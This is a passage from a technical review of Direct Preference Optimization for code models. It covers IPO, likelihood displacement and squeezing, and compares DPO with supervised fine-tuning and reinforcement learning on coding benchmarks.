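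When the goal is correct code, an infinite margin is acceptable in itself, because broken programs should have no probability. The finite optimum with β = 1 still leaves about 60 percent of the output broken. The problem is that most of the margin can come from making rejected programs less likely rather than making correct ones more likely. If the model already passes 90 percent of the time and all passing programs gain equally, their log-probabilities can rise by only about 0.1. With β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 1 requires the log-probability gap between passing and rejected programs to widen by 10, so almost all of the change must come from lowering the rejected programs. Rejected programs share most of their tokens with correct ones, so a network that learns to avoid them may also learn to avoid some correct programs.

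Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that labels with no uncertainty about which response is better do less harm in the older procedure, which uses a learned reward model. Fitting such labels exactly would require an infinite gap between the rewards of the two responses. In practice, a reward model never reaches that gap, particularly if developers regularize it, and its finite scores leave the KL penalty some influence. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

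### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues locate the problem in the log-odds of p, which grow without limit as p approaches 1. They define a general objective that maximizes the average of some increasing function of p, minus a KL penalty with strength τ, which plays the role of β. If the function is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is the same as DPO's. Using p itself, which never exceeds 1, gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Apart from a constant factor, its loss for one pair is

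loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the log of the policy's ratio π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x) minus the log of the same ratio under the reference model. With τ = 0.1 the target for h is 5. If the gap grows past the target, the loss rises again and training pushes it back.

Two small examples, neither involving a language model, show how τ affects DPO and IPO. In the first, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and A is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives A probability 1 for every τ, while IPO's gives it 0.993 when τ is 0.1, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.51 when τ is 10. In the second, tiny policies were trained over three ranked answers for 18,000 steps. DPO put all its probability on the top answer at every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ grew.

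A squared loss fits code fairly well because the reward is known. Fisch and colleagues study a general version in which the target for h is the difference between the two answers' known rewards, divided by β. IPO is the special case where the chosen answer has reward 1 and the rejected answer has reward 0. With test results as rewards, the target is 1/β when a passing program is paired with a failing one, and zero when both programs pass. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the optimal policy for penalized reinforcement learning if the pairs cover every possible answer and the policy can take any form.

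No dataset of programs covers every possible answer, and without that coverage IPO has the same flaw as DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. In the example where the two programs' log-probabilities fell by 2 and by 9, h is 7. With τ = 1/14 the target is also 7, so the IPO loss is exactly zero although the correct program has lost 86 percent of its probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, with an example where a third answer missing from the data leaves the loss with infinitely many minima.

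Fixing this requires some constraint on answers outside the pairs. Fisch and colleagues propose adding KL(π_ref ‖ π), an average over the reference model's answers that grows when the policy gives low probability to answers that are likely under the reference model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of a single good policy, whereas guarantees for DPO require coverage of the answers that any candidate policy might give. The proof is for a model that stores a separate value for each answer, which a language model does not do.

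### From minima to training runs

A proof about global minima identifies policies that minimize the loss, but it does not show which of them a training run approaches or how close the run gets before it stops. Developers start from the reference model and usually train briefly, so how the policy changes during training matters more than which policies minimize the loss.

In the simplest model, with one adjustable score per program, gradient descent never approaches the bad policy from Yin and colleagues. The gradient raises the score of the preferred program A, lowers that of the rejected program B by the same amount, and leaves that of C, which is not in the pair, unchanged. A's probability starts at 0.3 and reaches 0.59 once A's and B's scores have each moved by 1, when the margin is only 0.2 with β = 0.1. It then keeps rising toward 1, so DPO approaches the same policy as SFT on A.

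The result changes when programs share parameters. Fisch and colleagues analyse a model that ignores token order and has one score per token, shared by all programs. They prove that an upper bound on the chosen program's probability falls as training proceeds. Probability moves to strings that just repeat the token most characteristic of the chosen program. The chosen program's probability can still rise at first, however. For two 20-token programs that differ in one token, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and β = 0.1, it rises and then drops below its starting value only when the margin passes about 2.1, by which point the loss is down to 0.12.

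A transformer shares parameters in much more complicated ways, so neither of these models predicts its behaviour. Together they suggest that the loss allows the chosen program to lose probability, and that the way the network generalizes from one program to another determines whether this happens. Researchers have observed such drops in real training runs, including runs on code.

DPO's gradients shrink as the margin grows, which keeps a model away from the extreme minima but does little to prevent moderate damage. If the margin grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight, σ(−m), reaching a margin of 5 takes 56 times as many steps as reaching 1, and reaching 10 takes about 8,100 times as many. Training therefore cannot approach an infinite margin in practice. But in the opening example, the correct program had already lost 86 percent of its probability at a margin of 0.7, where the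 pair still has a weight of 0.33.

Developers can also stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept as a practical remedy for overfitting. In Fisch and colleagues' token-score model, however, the chosen answer's probability falls faster when the two answers are similar. They argue that stopping early enough to protect similar pairs may therefore leave the language model too little time to learn from dissimilar ones. Code datasets are likely to contain both kinds, since some pairs of programs differ in one comparison sign and others use different algorithms.

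Fresh samples address the missing labels more directly. If probability moves to a broken program C, new samples from the policy will soon include C, which will fail the tests and can enter the next round as a rejected program. If C passes, the move did not harm correctness. Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data. This is consistent with the argument, though their experiment used a dataset about safe and helpful answers rather than code. Sampling again does not remove the infinite target, and a problem whose samples all fail still yields no pair unless the developer keeps a passing program from an earlier round.

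## Measurements of probabilities during training

Developers usually monitor DPO training through the loss and the margin. *SynthCoder* (2025), a code-completion project, plots both, along with the share of pairs whose margin is positive. All three depend only on the margin, so none would show a fall in the chosen program's probability. Researchers have to record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected programs separately to see how each changes.

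*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium during training on 100 pairs of conversations. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average fell from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected answers and from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen ones. Developers would normally run far fewer than a thousand passes, but the average for the chosen answers had already fallen by 33 at the hundredth.

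Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven studies that report it. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the chosen answer's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined, much as in Fisch and colleagues' token-score model. Displacement does not happen in every run. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show training on Reddit summaries in which both the chosen and rejected answers became more likely.

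*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument from earlier work that the fall in chosen programs' log-probabilities is unavoidable. The argument equates the expected fall in log-probability with a KL divergence, which is never negative. This is correct for an average over everything the reference model writes, but chosen programs are a selection from that output. In the earlier example where 20 percent of programs pass and β = 0.1, the best policy lowers log-probabilities by 6.4 on average but raises the log-probability of every passing program.

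### Displacement with a single token

Earlier researchers had attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers or large numbers of training pairs. Razin and colleagues removed these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

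| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as in the last row, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In one catastrophic case, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

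Their explanation starts from how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a pair moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, which also changes the scores of all the other tokens.

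An example with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Let "Yes" be +1, the chosen token "No" −1 and the rejected token "Never" −2. The direction of movement is −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of that size raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 1, which reduces the loss, but the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" is now 7.4 times what it was. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and training also changes those numbers, which helps the chosen token.

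For longer answers, the hidden representations at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add them up over the chosen answer to get H⁺ and over the rejected answer to get H⁻, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, two chat datasets were sorted by the score, and DPO was run separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall, and in the groups with low scores the chosen answers became more likely.

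In the refusal experiment, which used a more practical task, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, sampled two answers per request from each model, and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. When they trained on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose.

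These pairs were sampled from the model being trained, so on-policy sampling does not by itself prevent displacement. In the same study, human-rated pairs of answers from various other models caused no displacement. The similarity of the two answers in a pair seems to have mattered more here than their source.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) look at a different cause, the downward push on the rejected answer. They analyse it in a plain softmax classifier, where each answer i has a score and a probability pᵢ. Pushing down a rejected answer R with step size s changes the scores as follows:

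- R's score falls by s(1 − p_R).
- Every other answer's score rises by s · pᵢ.

The most likely answer therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and R probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and s = 1. Before rescaling, A's probability grows by a factor of e^0.60 = 1.82, B's by 1.28 and C's by 1.15, while R's shrinks to 0.37 of its value. The softmax then divides the new values by their total, 1.58, so any answer whose factor is below 1.58 becomes less likely, including B and C.

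| | Start | Push R down | Push A down | Push R down and C up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.450 | 0.486 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.359 | 0.203 |
| C | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.308 |
| R | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The second column shows the squeezing effect: R loses only 0.008 but A gains 0.092, and nearly all of the difference comes from B and C. If C was the chosen answer, pushing R down has made C less likely. In the third column, the push is applied to the most likely answer instead, and all the others gain probability. Ren and Sutherland conclude that off-policy data is riskier, because rejected answers from another source often already have a low probability under the model.

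The last column adds the upward push on C. When both pushes act on the same softmax, the terms in pᵢ cancel, only the scores of C and R change, and C's probability more than doubles. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and say that squeezing dominates when the text before the two tokens differs. Squeezing therefore can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, where both tokens followed the same prompt. Explaining that result requires the account based on hidden representations.

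Ren and Sutherland tracked language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 500 of their 5,000 training pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The rise shows that the model's next-token predictions became more concentrated, but the tokens in the sum need not form an answer the model would ever write.

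They also tried making the rejected answers more likely before DPO by including them in the SFT stage. The other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47 percent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. This is fairly good evidence that squeezing had harmed the quality of chat answers, since the extra SFT data did not help on its own.

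### How the rejected answer affects the chosen one

Yuan and colleagues describe the interaction between the two pushes for any network. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small training step,

change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ C · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The chosen answer loses probability when the inner product g_w · g_l exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. This can happen only if the rejected gradient is the longer of the two, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. The CHES score has the same form, with summed hidden representations in place of gradients.

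Part of the reason is that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. The gradient on a token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token at 0.05 gets a gradient 19 times as large as a token at 0.95. As training makes the rejected answer less likely, the gradients on its tokens grow. The pair's weight can't correct this imbalance because it scales the chosen and rejected answers' gradients equally. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to pairs where the rejected answer is already unlikely and the weight often remains too large to suppress its gradient.

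Removing the rejected answers altogether could hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that lowering their probability shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs late in training, and suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than SFT. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also uses negative gradients. But GRPO lowers the probability of programs that the current policy has just written, which are less likely to be improbable under that policy already.

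### The measurement on code

Yin and colleagues made similar measurements on code models in 2025. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B on 2,500 randomly chosen pairs, covering correctness and efficiency. They picked 500 of these pairs as probes and, every 100 updates, recorded the average log-probability of several programs per problem. For correctness, these were the chosen and rejected programs and programs similar to each. For efficiency, they added programs that were faster or slower than the chosen one.

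SFT raised the probability of the chosen programs throughout training. DPO lowered the probability of every kind of program tracked, most of all the rejected programs and those similar to them. The chosen programs still lost probability when DPO was run after SFT. The model's most likely output gained probability, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

The comparison with SFT is less informative than it looks because the probes came from the training set, so SFT was directly raising their probability. The fall under DPO is more surprising, because DPO also pushes the probability of those programs up.

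The source of the pairs also matters. Yin and colleagues took their programs from human authors and from three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. These programs were off-policy for the models they trained, which had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be worst on off-policy pairs. The probe therefore doesn't establish that DPO would have the same effect on a model trained on its own passing and failing programs. Programs by different authors also tend to differ in many places, so the probe is a weak test of pairs that differ by a single bug.

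### Why one-token bugs are a special case

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. This program is correct:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

The rejected program is the same except for `range(n)`, which stops one number too early. For n = 3, it returns 3 instead of 6. The tokens before the bug cancel in the margin. The next token is a plus sign in the chosen program and a closing bracket in the rejected one. The two pushes act on the same softmax there, as in the last column of the table above, and DPO does what a developer would want.

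The problem arises in the last two lines. Both programs contain `total += i` and `return total`, but these tokens follow a correct loop header in one program and a faulty header in the other. Training pushes their probabilities up after the correct header and down after the faulty one. The hidden representations in the two contexts are nearly the same, so the pushes nearly cancel, and a small imbalance between them can outweigh the gain at the token that makes the header correct.

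With some made-up numbers, and treating the two parts of the program as independent, the formulas of Yuan and colleagues give:

| | ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w · g_l | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding token | 1 | 1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Shared ending | 100 | 121 | 105 | −5 | −16 |
| Whole program | 101 | 122 | 104 | −3 | −18 |

The changes are in units of C. The deciding token in the loop has become more likely, but the correct program as a whole has become less likely because its ending lost more than that token gained. If the chosen program's ending had the longer gradient, with 121 and 100 swapped, the correct program would gain 18 and the faulty one 3. Yuan and colleagues prove in simplified settings that the inner product grows as two answers share more tokens, and that it can be large and positive for whole answers while small and negative for individual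 tokens.

This concern goes back to 2024, when, according to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed that the chosen answer's log-probability fell during DPO if the edit distance within pairs was small. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict this drop. When they grouped chat pairs by edit distance, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, including most of the groups with similar answers.

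The disagreement may come partly from length. Suppose ‖H⁺‖² is 100. A rejected program with almost the same representations gives an inner product of about 99 and a CHES score of about −1. An unrelated program might give 60 and a score of −40 if it is of similar length, or 120 and a score of +20 if it is twice as long. By this measure, one-token bugs are riskier than most pairs of equal length but less risky than pairs with a long rejected answer. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had the longer answer on the rejected side. But they worked with chat data, where pairs that differ by one token are probably rare, so neither result settles the question for code. Some developers avoid the problem by confining the loss to the faulty region, as *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) does for hardware code.

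### Whether the lost probability does harm

In the example, the probability that `total += i` loses could go to `total = total + i`, which is also correct, or to `total += 1`, which returns 4 for n = 3. The chosen program's log-probability falls by the same amount either way. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that raising the likelihood of the better answers did not consistently improve a model's win rate.

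Squeezing could raise pass@1 if it moves probability to the model's top-ranked program and that program is correct. The Codex-S results described earlier fit this, since the model's top-ranked program was correct more often than a single random attempt. But on at least 33 percent of the problems, Codex-S could write a correct program while its top-ranked one was wrong, and there squeezing would take probability away from the correct programs.

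Comparing the total probability of all passing programs for a problem before and after training would show whether displacement harms correctness. There are too many such programs to list, but pass@1 at temperature 1 estimates their total probability. With 100 samples for each of 500 probe problems, this takes 50,000 programs per checkpoint, and the sampling error in the average is at most about 0.2 percentage points. If the chosen programs become less likely while this total rises, the displacement is harmless for correctness, at least as measured by the tests. If both fall, the displacement is probably doing harm.

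No published study seems to have tracked both the probability of the chosen programs and the pass rate on the same code problems during DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on pairs of passing and failing programs and reports pass rates over three training runs, but it does not track the probability of the chosen programs.

Yin and colleagues also tested two of the probed models, both trained on the full set of 3,868 correctness pairs, on 500 separate problems with five attempts at each. DPO raised the number of problems solved from 47 to 55 for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and lowered it from 43 to 40 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Both changes are small enough to be mostly chance. If the chosen programs lost probability in both models, as the probe suggests, the loss did not clearly reduce correctness in either.

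## Comparisons of DPO with supervised training and reinforcement learning

Several teams have compared DPO, SFT and reinforcement learning on code, starting each method from the same model. DPO performed poorly in the first large comparison.

### Code Llama on APPS and CodeContests

Besides proving their theorem, Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on programming problems. They ran SFT first, then trained the resulting model further with either PPO or DPO. In PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

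The APPS experiments used an iterative form of DPO. In each round, the model wrote five programs per problem, the tests were used to label them, and the model was trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. When none of the five programs passed, a correct human solution from the dataset served as the chosen program. The trained model then became the reference model and wrote the programs for the next round.

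The table gives pass@5 in percent. The last column is an average weighted by the number of test problems at each level (1,000, 3,000 and 1,000).

| Model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
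| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

Iterative DPO started from the SFT model and scored below it at every size and every level. At 7B it solved about 40 percent fewer problems, while the drop at 13B was small enough to be partly chance. PPO didn't beat SFT at 7B either. It gained a little at 13B and a lot at 34B, probably because PPO with a pass-or-fail reward learns only from problems where some sample passes, and larger models pass more often.

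On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues trained only the 34B model, and only on Python. They sampled 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. For plain DPO, they paired correct and incorrect human programs from the dataset.

| Method | Validation problems solved (%) | Test problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO on human programs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
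| Iterative DPO | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the data, the DPO model solved no problems and wrote many "meaningless code snippets". This looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement, but that is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not report log-probabilities for this run. Of the 165 test problems, PPO solved 37 and SFT solved 25. This difference suggests that PPO is better, and the APPS results make that more convincing. The drop from SFT's 25 to DPO's zero is clearly not due to chance.

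### Tuning, reference models and borrowed solutions

PPO's win took a good deal of tuning. Xu and colleagues added three changes one after another to a standard version and measured each on APPS with the 34B model:

| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
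| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Normalizing the advantages rescales them within each batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady. The moving reference model is a slow average of the policy's recent parameters, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the SFT model. Without these changes, PPO scored far below iterative DPO at every level, so a developer who ran both methods with default settings would have concluded that DPO was better.

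Xu and colleagues also did some tuning of DPO, trying several batch sizes and reporting the best. At 13B they also varied β, and average pass@5 on APPS was 12.6 percent with β = 0.05, 12.0 with 0.1 and 12.3 with 0.2. None of these beat SFT, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain the result. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the original default. They trained DPO for a single epoch on code because performance deteriorated, while they ran PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

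The choice of reference model mattered far more than β. DPO averaged 0.24 percent pass@5 on APPS when it started from the pretrained 13B model without SFT, against 12.8 percent from the SFT model. PPO reached 13.8 percent from the pretrained model and 15.1 percent from the SFT model. The pretrained model was therefore an adequate starting point, and the failure came from training it with DPO on those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended SFT on the chosen answers for this situation, and here the step was essential.

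A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the same team's DPO worked on dialogue. It beat SFT on a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. On a safety dataset, 99.9 percent of iterative DPO's answers were safe, compared with 99.5 percent of PPO's, though PPO's answers were more helpful.

The use of human solutions as chosen programs is a more serious concern. Even the 34B SFT model solved only 38.6 percent of introductory test problems in five attempts, and far fewer of the harder ones. If it did about as well on the training problems, most pairs consisted of a human program and one of the model's own failures. Human and model-written programs differ in naming, layout and choice of algorithm, and a model can widen the margin by learning those differences without learning anything about correctness. The chosen programs were probably off-policy for most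 problems, although iterative DPO is usually described as an on-policy method. PPO did not train on human programs at this stage, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from the difference in training data.

### SFT against DPO on six smaller models

Yin and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They set aside 500 problems from the APPS test set for evaluation and built training pairs from the other 4,500, because problems in the APPS training set have few tests. Each model made five attempts per problem. The table gives pass@5 in percent:

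| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

SFT beat DPO on all six models. On average, SFT added 4.6 points to the original model's score and DPO added 1.6. Running DPO after SFT lowered pass@5 for five models and left the sixth unchanged. SFT was also faster, taking an average of 122 minutes for the correctness task, compared with 219 for DPO.

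Yin and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and most of the individual differences are small. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the drop from 27.0 to 25.8 percent is six problems out of 500. The consistent direction of the changes is stronger evidence. If DPO after SFT made no difference, five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the six models shared the same training data and test problems. I read the result as fairly good evidence that DPO added nothing after SFT here, and as weak evidence that it did harm.

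SFT had an advantage in this design because its targets came from people and much larger models. Training a 1B or 7B model to imitate these programs teaches it skills it lacks, whereas DPO only changes how likely the chosen program is relative to the rejected one. The result may therefore reflect the benefit of learning from stronger programmers more than a difference between the two losses. The study does not include SFT on the models' own passing samples, which would have separated these explanations.

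SFT on other people's programs doesn't always help, either. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2 to 54.9 percent, a loss of 12 problems out of 164. Its average on a benchmark covering several programming languages fell only from 57.8 to 57.6 percent.

It is also unclear what the pairs contrast. Yin and colleagues write that they removed every solution that failed any test, which left 120,833 correct programs. They then describe scoring the programs by the tests they pass, with more credit for tests that few programs pass, and pairing the highest-scoring program that compiled with the lowest-scoring one. But if every remaining program passes every test, they all get the same score, and the choice of chosen and rejected program is arbitrary. DPO could then learn nothing about correctness from the pairs, while SFT would still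 be training on a correct program.

The scoring more likely used the programs from before the filter, in which case most rejected programs did fail some tests. But the description is ambiguous, and this matters a lot because the comparison's main finding is that rejected programs did not help. The paper also does not report the β or learning rate used for DPO.

Both this study and the APPS experiments with Code Llama measured pass@5, which squeezing could lower even where the success rate of a single attempt improves. Neither reports pass@1 on APPS, so the size of this effect is unknown.

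### Speed and other goals

Yin and colleagues also tested their expectation that DPO would be more useful for goals such as speed. For their efficiency pairs, they paired the fastest correct program for each problem with the slowest, measured by the number of processor instructions. They report the efficiency rate, which is the share of passing programs that are faster than the APPS baseline solution, and Efficient@5, which is the chance that at least one of five programs passes and is faster than the baseline.

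| Model | Efficiency rate, SFT | Efficiency rate, SFT then DPO | Efficient@5, SFT | Efficient@5, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 93.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 77.1 | 80.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 85.9 | 90.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.7 | 81.0 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 83.7 | 85.3 | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.5 | 85.9 | 18.4 | 18.8 |

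DPO after SFT raised the efficiency rate in five of the six models, the opposite of the pattern for correctness. But the rate excludes programs that fail, so it can rise while the model solves fewer problems. For example, Magicoder's rate rose by 1.6 points while the number of problems with a fast, correct solution fell from 105 to 92. The four models that improved on Efficient@5 gained only one or two problems each. Across all six models, the total number of problems with a fast, correct solution fell slightly, from 384 to 376. DPO seems to have made the passing programs faster without increasing the number of problems for which users get a fast program.

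The results for the other goals only partly fit the proposed division. For conciseness, adding DPO after SFT raised the share of passing programs shorter than the baseline in all six models. Complexity should behave the same way under that division, but adding DPO lowered the chance of a simple and correct program in five of the six models. For security, where Yin and colleagues expected SFT to be enough, adding DPO helped three models and hurt three.

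### DPO before online reinforcement learning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) viewed DPO much more favourably in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 3,768 problems. They built the SFT and DPO data by sampling 100 programs per problem from the same model. SFT used the fastest passing programs. DPO used pairs of passing and failing programs, pairs of faster and slower passing programs, or a mixture.

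SFT and DPO were each trained for about 49 updates, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 1,024. SFT made ten passes over 5,000 examples, and DPO made one pass over 50,000 pairs.

For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO and a related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO subtracts from each program's reward the average reward of the other programs in its group. Unlike GRPO, it does not then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This matters when rewards are nearly equal. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem pass, and tiny speed differences give eight of them a reward of 1.00 and the other eight 1.02. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half the programs had failed. RLOO gives about −0.01 and +0.01. Since timing measurements are noisy, GRPO can learn from noise.

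The models were then tested on EvalPerf, which has 109 problems, and Mercury, which has 256 problems from the LeetCode website. Each benchmark's speed score is based on how a program's running time compares with that of other solutions to the same problem.

| Training | EvalPerf pass@1 | Mercury pass@1 | EvalPerf speed | Mercury speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| SFT | 79.2 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 66.4 |
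| DPO, half speed pairs | 81.9 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 72.2 |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 71.5 |
| GRPO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 84.3 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 79.0 |

DPO beat SFT on correctness on both benchmarks, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found. Here the passing programs came from the model itself, so SFT had no stronger model to imitate. This supports the suspicion that much of SFT's lead in the earlier study came from imitating larger models.

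With correctness pairs only, DPO also had the highest EvalPerf pass@1 in the table. On Mercury it was close to GRPO and about three points behind RLOO. The reinforcement-learning runs also rewarded speed, so they did not optimize for pass rates alone. Even so, a single round of DPO on a model's own programs came close to reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that the loss itself is unsuited to code.

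Feng and colleagues concluded that it is best to use DPO first, mainly for correctness, and then RLOO for speed. Compared with the untrained model, this raised pass@1 by 10.2 points and the speed score by 7.8 points, averaged over the two benchmarks. Compared with RLOO alone, it raised pass@1 by 1.9 points on EvalPerf and 0.9 on Mercury, or roughly two problems on each. It raised the speed score more, by 6.9 and 3.0 points. The evidence that starting with DPO leads to faster code is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the final pass rate.

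Differences of a few points in this table may also be noise. The team chose a mixture with 10 percent speed pairs for the first stage. The DPO model listed beside the final result, apparently trained on that mixture, scored 81.6 percent on EvalPerf and 84.4 percent on Mercury. Both scores are lower than those with no speed pairs and those with 50 percent, which is hard to explain unless results vary by a few points from run to run.

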